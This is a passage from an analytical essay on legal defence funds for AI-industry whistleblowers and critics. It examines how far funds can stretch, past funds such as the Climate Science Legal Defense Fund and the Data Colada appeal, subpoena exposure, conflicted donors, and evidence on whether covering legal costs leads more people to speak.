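The LASST figure is far too high, because LASST would have to close everything else to spend all its assets on lawyers. Suppose instead that it could spend a third of its 2024 revenue, about $250,000, on outside lawyers each year, though that share is a guess. A two-year defence costs $100,000 a year, so LASST could fund two at once. The Signals Network could fund one with almost its entire protection budget, and Psst probably couldn't fund any. Together the funds could support about three dissenters through long lawsuits, with almost nothing left for anyone else.

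An opponent that is very expensive to fight would reduce that number further. OpenAI claimed more than $1 million in expenses for getting xAI's lawsuit dismissed, which is more than the total assets of any of the three funds in these filings.

A fund can help in many more disputes if it pays for early legal work rather than a full defence. At the prices in the earlier examples, $200,000 would pay for one full defence, four anti-SLAPP motions or 33 written objections to subpoenas. The fund could also recover some of the cost of successful motions from fee awards, if the grant agreement requires the dissenter to pass that money back.

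But a fund that pays for the first stage may find it hard to stop there. Take a fund with $300,000 that backs three critics in California. As before, each anti-SLAPP motion costs $50,000 and has a 60% chance of success, and a critic who loses the motion needs another $200,000. After fee awards, the average cost is $100,000 per critic, so the fund seems to have exactly enough. If two or more critics lose their motions, however, it needs at least $500,000. The chance of that, if the cases are independent, is:

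$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

The fund would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of being unable to finish paying for the legal work it started. A fund of this size should probably promise to pay only for the early stages of a case, and tell its clients so, unless a larger donor agrees to cover any shortfall.

### Earlier defence funds

Scientists and journalists faced this problem before AI researchers did, and they tried several solutions.

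The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund began in 2011, when supporters of climate scientist Michael Mann raised money for his lawyers. A campaign group was using Virginia's public-records law to demand his emails from a university where he had worked. The organisers then turned the appeal into a permanent charity with its own lawyers. The fund's *Scientific Integrity Reporting Project* offers free legal advice, and potentially representation, to people in science who are considering a whistleblower complaint.

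Employing lawyers makes sense for a fund that mostly gives advice. A hypothetical staff lawyer who costs $150,000 a year and advises clients for 1,000 hours costs $150 an hour, compared with $400 for the outside lawyer in the earlier example. The saving disappears if one big lawsuit occupies the lawyer for months. LASST has its own lawyers, who could help researchers who need someone to read a contract or answer a threatening letter.

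The Data Colada appeal raised money to defend a single lawsuit. Data Colada is a blog where three academics examine suspicious research data. In 2023 they published evidence that several papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, contained manipulated data. She denied misconduct and sued them and Harvard for $25 million. Other academics started a crowdfunding page, which raised more than $300,000. The estimate on the page was that the bloggers' defence could cost from $50,000 to $600,000, depending on how far the case went. A judge dismissed the claims against the bloggers in September 2024, 13 months after Gino sued.

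The result is encouraging, but the bloggers had unusual advantages. They were well known, thousands of academics understood their work, and their evidence was already public. A safety researcher accused of leaking confidential documents could not show donors the evidence, and her lawyer would probably tell her to say little. Choosing a fundraising target is also hard, as the top of the appeal's estimate was 12 times the bottom. Organisers who collect enough for a motion to dismiss may have to raise money again if the case goes to discovery.

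The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which began in 2023 with seed money from Google, helps pay for lawyers for people facing legal threats over good-faith security research. Outside testers of AI models are natural applicants. A tester who had found a flaw that exposed users' files would have a straightforward claim to funding. If she had published a jailbreak, the fund would first have to decide whether that counted as security research, a question that also limits many companies' safe harbours. Because Google also develops AI, a researcher it had threatened would want to know who decides on grants.

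Reporters Shield, a membership scheme for investigative news organisations, also launched in 2023. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, set it up with the Vance Center, a legal nonprofit in New York. Members pay an annual fee, and the scheme helps defend them against lawsuits meant to silence them. The US Agency for International Development promised up to $9 million in startup funding. The Trump administration dismantled that agency in 2025, so any similar scheme should have more than one large donor.

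AI watchdogs could run a small version. If 40 groups each paid $2,500 a year, they would raise $100,000 a year, enough for one full defence at a time. But several groups may face legal action at once. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits within a few months in 2025. If each had needed $30,000 for a written objection and a court fight, the total would have been $210,000, more than two years of fees. The scheme would need either a large reserve or an insurer to cover costs above a certain amount.

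### Damages for breaking a confidentiality agreement

Suppose an engineer asks a fund to pay what she would owe if she breaks her confidentiality agreement. Her lawyer thinks she would probably lose the case, but she believes the public needs to know what she knows.

LASST's fund covers legal expenses, but neither LASST nor The Signals Network lists damages among the costs it covers. Psst.org can cover any expense, according to AIWI's guide, but it decides case by case and would have good reasons to refuse to pay damages. All three organisations say they won't support illegal activity. A breach of contract isn't normally a crime, but the engineer may have broken the law if she also took trade secrets or opened files she had no right to see.

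If the fund agrees to pay before the engineer speaks, the company can sue it for inducing a breach of contract. The fund would then have to defend itself with money that donors gave for whistleblowers. This accusation is much harder to make if the fund agrees to help only after she has spoken.

Some supporters of AI whistleblowers have nonetheless suggested raising money in advance to cover any penalties. They argue that most people would be too frightened to speak out if they could only hope for help afterwards, which is probably true. But donors would have to decide what the information was worth before seeing it. If the engineer described it to help them decide, she might already be breaking her agreement. Insiders might also start waiting for an offer before reporting something urgent.

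At the rate Meta is seeking from Wynn-Williams, damages for 14 breaches would exceed LASST's total assets in 2024. The money would also go to the company, so people who donated to hold AI developers to account would end up paying one of them. And a company that knew a fund would cover the damages would have less reason to settle for a small amount.

A fund can do more good by paying lawyers to challenge the agreement, since courts won't enforce every confidentiality clause. For the dissenter in the earlier examples, a grant covering all $200,000 of her legal fees would cut her expected cost from $250,000 to $50,000. She would still face a 10% chance of a $500,000 judgment that she couldn't pay. If that happened, a private donor or a trust could help her pay it and wouldn't have to justify the payment as charity.

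### When a company subpoenas the fund

A dissenter who applies to a fund creates a record that a company might try to obtain. This is a practical worry for LASST, which OpenAI subpoenaed along with other nonprofits in 2025.

LASST both makes grants and campaigns. According to its fundraising profile, it helped organise Not For Private Gain, the coalition against OpenAI's restructuring, and helped write the brief that Encode filed in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI therefore had a better reason to ask LASST about that brief than is apparent from the list of court filings. But a request for everything LASST held on OpenAI's governance could also have covered the file of an OpenAI employee who had asked LASST for help.

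Attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, would protect much of that file. AIWI says all three organisations offer conversations covered by the privilege. But the privilege often doesn't cover the client's name or the fact that someone else paid the fees, so a bank transfer marked with the employee's name could be enough to identify her.

Psst encrypts what people put in its Safe so that only its legal team can read it. This protects the contents well against hackers, but a court can still order people who hold a key to use it. If a judge demanded the contents, Psst's lawyers would have to rely on legal arguments to withhold them.

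Applicants can reduce the risk by revealing little at first. All three organisations allow an anonymous first consultation. LASST asks people to begin with a very general description of their situation and leave out anything that might breach an employer's confidentiality rules. AIWI suggests approaching one fund at a time, unless the matter is urgent, so that fewer people know about the case.

The funds themselves could do more to limit what a subpoena would reveal. A fund could pay the dissenter's law firm and identify the case by a number, keep applications apart from its campaign files, and delete old records on a fixed schedule. It would have to adopt the schedule before any dispute, because destroying documents after a subpoena arrives, or when a lawsuit is likely, can be a serious offence. LASST could also put its grants in a separate organisation that doesn't campaign. That would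 add administrative costs, but a company would find it harder to justify asking a pure grant-maker about a restructuring.

A fund also needs money for its own lawyers. Objecting to a subpoena and arguing the objection in court would cost $30,000 at the prices given earlier. That would be more than a quarter of The Signals Network's annual protection budget.

### A donor with a stake in the dispute

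In 2018 Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, gave a journalist internal information about waste and damaged batteries. Tesla sued him for taking confidential data and at one stage sought $167 million. Tripp countersued for defamation. A short seller, an investor who profits when share prices fall, reportedly helped pay his lawyers. Tripp settled in 2020 and agreed to pay Tesla $400,000.

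The short seller had an obvious reason to want Tesla embarrassed, which gave Tesla an easy way to question Tripp's motives. That doesn't make Tripp's information false, and without the money he might have had to give up much sooner. But the funding also created a risk for him, because a donor betting against the shares may prefer a long public fight when a quiet settlement would be better for the client. The donor can stop paying even though the lawyer has to follow the client's wishes.

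AI dissenters will often meet donors who have their own interest in the lawsuit. A rival laboratory would gain from a case that slowed OpenAI down, and Musk has a competing company and a grievance against OpenAI. OpenAI said it sent its subpoenas to find out about this kind of funding.

Donors with much better motives can cause a milder version of the problem. Tallinn has supported work on AI risk for many years, but he also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. If an OpenAI employee accepted a grant from LASST, OpenAI's lawyers could tell a jury that an investor in its main competitor helped pay for her case. An Anthropic employee might worry that LASST would hesitate to offend an important donor. There is no sign that Tallinn has interfered in a case. A panel of recommenders evaluates applications for his funding, although he can adjust the final amounts.

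Tallinn's money also supports several groups a dissenter might turn to. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode and $251,000 for OAISIS, now called AIWI. In 2024 it recommended $31,000 for The Midas Project. If Tallinn stopped giving, or if a court case tied up his money, these groups could all run short of funds at the same time.

The Signals Network has a wider range of donors, but some also have disputes with AI companies. These include the New York Times, which sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI subpoenaed.

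A fund that refused money from everyone with an interest in AI would probably have very little left. It could reasonably refuse competitors and people betting on a company's shares, and publish the names of its other large donors. A donor supporting a single case could pay the full amount at the start into an irrevocable trust with an independent trustee, and then could not threaten to withdraw the money if the dissenter decided to settle. The dissenter should still assume that the company will find out who paid, and consider before accepting whether she would be comfortable naming the donor under oath.

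## Whether paying legal costs changes who speaks

The case for covering a dissenter's legal costs assumes that the money would lead more people to speak up. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Legal costs are large compared with what a dissenter can afford.
2. A rich opponent can impose them even if its legal claims are weak.
3. People foresee this and stay silent.
4. If someone else covered the costs, more people would speak.

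Well-documented disputes support the first two. The evidence for the other two is thinner, mainly because people who said nothing are hard to count.

### What three disputes cost

None of these disputes was about AI safety, but each set a critic against a much richer opponent.

| Critic | Opponent | Legal costs | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Matters, a nonprofit | X Corp. and its affiliates, plus federal and state investigators | About $15 million by July 2025 | The group and its donors, with some bills left unpaid |
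| *Mother Jones*, a nonprofit magazine | Frank VanderSloot, a billionaire | $2 million to $2.5 million | Mostly an insurer, then the magazine and its readers |
| Tyler Shultz, a junior employee | Theranos, a blood-testing company | $400,000 to $500,000 | His parents |

Media Matters has had to fight X's lawsuit in Texas and X's affiliates in Ireland and Singapore. Common Dreams' *'The Orban Playbook'* cites a *New York Times* report that Media Matters had run up $15 million in legal expenses and cut its staff in half. That is 75 times the $200,000 defence in the earlier examples, but X's lawsuits account for only part of it. The total also includes the cost of resisting investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two state attorneys general.

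Donors grew nervous as the legal bills rose. One major donor suggested that the group consider closing, according to Fox News (2025), and a law firm demanded $4 million in unpaid fees, according to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. Both outlets were relaying reporting by the *Times*. The FTC settled in May 2026, with each side bearing its own costs, Mondaq reports. A month later, *Media Matters' Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026) reported more layoffs.

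VanderSloot sued *Mother Jones* in Idaho over a 2012 article about his politics. He asked for $74,999, just below the threshold for moving the case to federal court, according to Techdirt's *Mother Jones Wins Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Filed By Billionaire* (2015). The defence cost the magazine and its insurer more than $2 million according to Techdirt, or more than $2.5 million according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The magazine's share was $650,000, so the insurer apparently paid around 70%.

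*Mother Jones* would therefore have saved a lot of money by giving VanderSloot everything he asked for. After it won, readers gave $160,000 in a week, and another publisher's defence fund offered to match donations up to $74,999, the magazine reported in *Why We're Stuck With $650,000 in Legal Fees, Despite Beating the Billionaire* (2015). Even with the full match, it was still more than $400,000 short of covering its legal fees.

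Shultz reported problems with Theranos's tests to a regulator and then to a journalist. The company accused him of leaking trade secrets and breaking his non-disclosure agreement, according to KQED. It never sued him, but his parents spent $400,000 to $500,000 on lawyers. He told Uproxx, in *$400k And Years Of Harassment*, that his family had been warned that in a good scenario they would spend $2 million on a lawsuit and win.

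These cases are famous partly because they were so expensive, so they show how high costs can go rather than what is typical. AIWI's range of $20,000 to $200,000 for retaliation disputes is probably a better guide to an ordinary case. A researcher with $150,000 in savings could pay the bottom of that range without help, but not the top. The first premise is true of most individuals and small nonprofits in serious disputes, but not of every dispute or of insiders with millions in shares.

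### Can a rich opponent impose the costs even with a weak case?

Shultz is the clearest example. He was right about Theranos, and in January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of four charges of defrauding investors, but this did not reduce his parents' legal bill. Most of the pressure on him came before any judge could have considered the company's accusations.

*Mother Jones* won its case but could not realistically recover its fees. Idaho had no anti-SLAPP law, and the judge had specified that VanderSloot's lawsuit was not frivolous. His complaint had some basis, since the article contained errors that the magazine corrected, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Combining Forces* (2025). A case can be good enough to avoid that label and still lose. (Idaho has since adopted a version of the uniform anti-SLAPP act, so a publisher in the same position today would have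 a better chance of getting its money back.)

Media Matters is weaker evidence for this premise because X might still win the main Texas lawsuit. The case was ongoing in April 2026, when a judge ordered the group to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that X also avoided an anti-SLAPP motion by suing in a Texas federal court.

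The merits of a case matter much more in a favourable court. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got X's lawsuit dismissed in California in under eight months. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, received $1.925 million under California's anti-SLAPP law after the charity Planet Aid sued it for libel. But that took six years, and *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that the expense weakened the newsroom. It later merged with *Mother Jones*, partly to share the cost of insurance and lawyers.

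So the second premise is largely true of the early costs, which a rich opponent can impose almost anywhere. Who ultimately pays them depends heavily on the state and the court.

### Do people stay silent because of legal costs?

Some of the best evidence that the prospect of legal bills can silence publishers comes from Idaho before the *Mother Jones* case. According to reporting by Glenn Greenwald, summarised by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, VanderSloot and his company often threatened to sue local bloggers who criticised him, and several news organisations took down stories for fear of an expensive lawsuit. The account doesn't establish how many of the stories were accurate.

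In the ten months before X sued Media Matters, the group's reporter Eric Hananoki wrote 16 reports criticising Musk and X over extremist content. He had written none about Musk between the start of the litigation and March 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault* (2025). These figures come from the group's own lawsuit against X for damages, and they cover only one reporter. He was also a defendant, and lawyers often advise defendants to say less about the people suing them.

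Within 24 hours of X's lawsuit, Texas's attorney general also demanded the group's records. A judge later found that this demand had led Hananoki to curtail his investigations of X "out of fear of harassment, threats, and retaliation", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. It is impossible to tell from his output how much of the reduction was due to the attorney general's investigation and how much to X's lawsuit.

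In its order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington considered similar evidence about the FTC's demand for documents. The judges noted sworn statements that Media Matters had avoided reporting on an FTC merger decision, that some collaborators had cut off contact and that fewer groups were inviting it to join campaigns. The FTC didn't dispute those effects at that stage but argued that the group had caused them itself. The court had rejected a similar argument in the Texas case, because Media Matters had reasonably tried to avoid creating material it might have to hand over.

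This is good evidence that legal pressure can silence people, including people who aren't its target. But both rulings concern government demands, and a watchdog afraid of exposing its sources will still be afraid if a donor pays its lawyers.

#### AI company staff

The evidence about AI staff is more recent and less direct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, but all four current ones signed anonymously, according to the text of the letter in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

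That pattern suggests that fear of losing a job mattered more than fear of a lawsuit. A company can sue former employees as easily as current ones over a confidentiality agreement, but it can't dismiss them. The numbers are tiny, though, and people who had already resigned over safety may have been bolder anyway.

AIWI has also surveyed people inside the leading AI companies. Most didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. People who aren't sure they have anything to report may never consider legal fees. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they were afraid of retaliation, but retaliation could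 mean a lawsuit, dismissal or being shunned by colleagues.

In 2026, AIWI invited staff at six companies to take another anonymous survey about speaking up, and it plans to publish the results. A survey like this would be more useful here if it asked about legal costs separately from pay, shares and reputation. Researchers could also describe the same safety problem to every respondent and randomly vary who would pay for a lawyer. Answers to hypothetical questions are an imperfect guide to behaviour, but such a test would include people who have never spoken up.

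Most case studies leave out people who stayed silent. AIWI's collection of insiders' stories covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports, all from people who raised a concern. Interviews with them could easily understate the effect of legal costs, because they exclude anyone the costs deterred. Press coverage can overstate it, because reporters are more likely to write about a whistleblower who loses a house than one who sends a report and hears nothing more. Neither kind of evidence shows what share of worried employees would speak if they had a lawyer.

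### Would covering the costs lead more people to speak?

The most relevant research is about rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, and the False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against it. This suggests that rewards encourage employees to speak, but health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, including how heavily the government regulates it.

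Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) deal with that problem better in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They studied appeals court rulings that had made whistleblowing under the same Act more rewarding, and found that people filed more lawsuits afterwards. This is fairly strong evidence that money affects whether people report fraud, but it doesn't isolate the effect of legal fees. A successful whistleblower under the Act gets legal fees from the company and also a share of what the government recovers, and a defence fund offers nothing comparable to that share. Protecting people from a possible $200,000 loss may persuade fewer of them to speak than the chance of receiving millions.

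Studies of speech before and after anti-SLAPP laws would address the question more directly, but good ones are hard to find. A researcher could compare critical reporting in states that adopted the uniform act at different times. This comparison is difficult because a national newspaper or an AI researcher with a blog can be sued in several states, so one state's law protects them only partly.

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, 2022) provides closer evidence. It found that workers posted more negative information in online reviews of employers after three states stopped companies from using non-disclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct. This suggests that lowering legal risk can lead ordinary employees to criticise their employers. But these laws removed a restriction on speech, whereas a defence fund leaves the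 restriction in place and pays for the legal dispute over it.

Shultz's experience suggests that paying legal costs can also help people stand by what they have already said. He had contacted the regulator and the journalist before his parents spent anything on lawyers, so their money wasn't why he started. It probably helped him refuse when Theranos's lawyers pressed him to sign a statement that he had never spoken to the *Wall Street Journal*. The statement was false, and signing it would have given the company a way to discredit both him and the newspaper. Shultz told Uproxx that other sources had faced the same lawyers without one of their own, and that some may have retracted what they had said, though he didn't know which.

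If Shultz is typical, covering legal costs helps people keep speaking out more than it persuades them to start. That would still be valuable. The *Journal* reporter, John Carreyrou, told NPR that he couldn't have broken the story without Shultz and two other employees, according to Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022). But Shultz thought that someone would have caught Theranos sooner or later, and that he had probably only made it happen sooner.

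### Equity, careers and visas

The threat of losing equity may deter dissenters more than lawyers' fees do. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He understood from the paperwork and his messages with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) in 60 days if he refused. Sayidali and colleagues valued that equity at nearly $2 million, almost eight times the $250,000 expected cost of a lawsuit in the earlier example.

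Kokotajlo refused anyway, without a defence fund. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more than the equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which helped him more than a litigator could have in the same time.

In his public statement, he mentions no threat to sue him and writes that OpenAI "accepted my decision, and we parted ways". Refusing to sign also lowered his legal risk, because the company couldn't accuse him of breaking an agreement he hadn't signed, although he still had to keep its secrets. He faced a contractual threat to his wealth rather than a large legal bill.

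Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, describes a similar choice. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially for leaking information. He says the real reason was that he had shared a memo about poor security with the board. He was about to receive close to $1 million in equity. By his account, OpenAI offered it to him if he signed its exit documents, and he declined.

Other AI company staff resigned publicly in 2026. It is unclear whether any of them received a legal threat, which makes their decisions hard to interpret. A researcher who speaks without a defence fund when she expects no lawsuit might not do so if she expected to be sued.

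A current employee can lose much more than vested shares. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and that they could then lose valuable future payouts. Dyck and his co-authors found that in 82% of cases with a named employee, the person lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A defence fund could pay for an immigration lawyer but couldn't employ the researcher.

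Money for lawyers does help with some of these losses. If a company threatens to cancel $2 million of vested equity, spending $200,000 to contest it makes sense even at fairly poor odds, but a dissenter with no cash may be unable to do so. Unvested equity is harder to keep because she usually has no right to it after she leaves, unless she can prove that the company dismissed her illegally.

Some dissenters' careers also recover. AIWI reports that Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project and that William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, works at Anthropic. Both became well known, which probably helped. A junior engineer who raised the same concern might not do as well.

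This objection is convincing for current employees with a lot of unvested equity or an insecure visa. Covering their legal fees would probably change few of their decisions about whether to speak. It is much less convincing for an outside critic or a small watchdog. The Midas Project had no OpenAI shares or jobs to lose, so legal costs were a much larger part of what it risked. Former employees fall in between, depending on what they still own.

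### Would it encourage false accusations?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the consequences. A critic whose legal fees are covered might check her facts less carefully, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might invent a safety concern to protect herself.

In *Whistleblower protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested a similar question in a laboratory experiment. Participants made more reports, both true and false, when they could easily get protection from dismissal. The false reports made it less worthwhile for prosecutors to investigate. Stricter conditions for protection reduced this problem. The participants played for modest sums and risked no real career, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an AI company, but the same problem could plausibly arise there.

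Dey and her co-authors found more reassuring evidence in real cases. When rewards improved, the government joined a larger share of lawsuits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. A flood of bad claims should have lowered both shares. But whistleblowers collect a reward only if their case succeeds, which discourages made-up claims. A defence fund pays a whistleblower's lawyers whether the case is won or lost, so it needs another way to discourage such claims.

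The simplest approach is to pay for lawyers and leave the dissenter responsible for damages. In the earlier example, she would still have a 10% chance of owing $500,000, and someone who had made up the accusation would be much more likely to owe damages. A fund can also look at the evidence before paying for an expensive stage of the case, and stop paying if she turns out to have lied.

But too strict a test would shut out honest people. The *Mother Jones* article contained errors, and the magazine still deserved a defence. About half of the AI staff in AIWI's survey doubted their own judgement, so a fund might get better results by paying early for a few hours with a lawyer and an independent technical expert. That would help an employee with a real concern to state it accurately, and might persuade one who had misread a test result to drop the matter.

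### Secrets and rivals

AI companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who later criticised the company's subpoenas to nonprofits, objected that this would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He also argued that leaks from AI companies could be dangerous even when people meant well. He thought it would have been enough to ask that staff be free to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

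He was right that a promise to protect any disclosure would be too broad, and so would a fund that offered to defend every leak. But without a paid lawyer, an employee usually decides alone what to send to whom. A lawyer can tell her which documents to leave out and who can lawfully receive the rest. Paying for that advice seems more likely to prevent reckless leaks than to cause them.

The remaining worry is that a rival company could pay a dissenter's lawyers to hurt a competitor. Defence funds can reduce this conflict of interest by refusing such money or disclosing it. Accurate criticism of one AI company will usually help its rivals, whoever pays the legal costs. A court or regulator can examine whether a model is dangerous without considering who benefits, though a jury may reasonably want to know who paid.

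Rich people can also use this kind of fund against critics. After losing to *Mother Jones*, VanderSloot announced a "Guardian of True Liberty Fund" to help people sue the magazine and "other liberal press", and pledged the first $1 million, according to East Idaho News' *VanderSloot*. An AI executive could do the same for people who wanted to sue safety campaigners. If both sides set up funds, the AI industry could easily outspend its critics, so critics would do better under rules that let a judge end a weak lawsuit early, whoever is paying for it.
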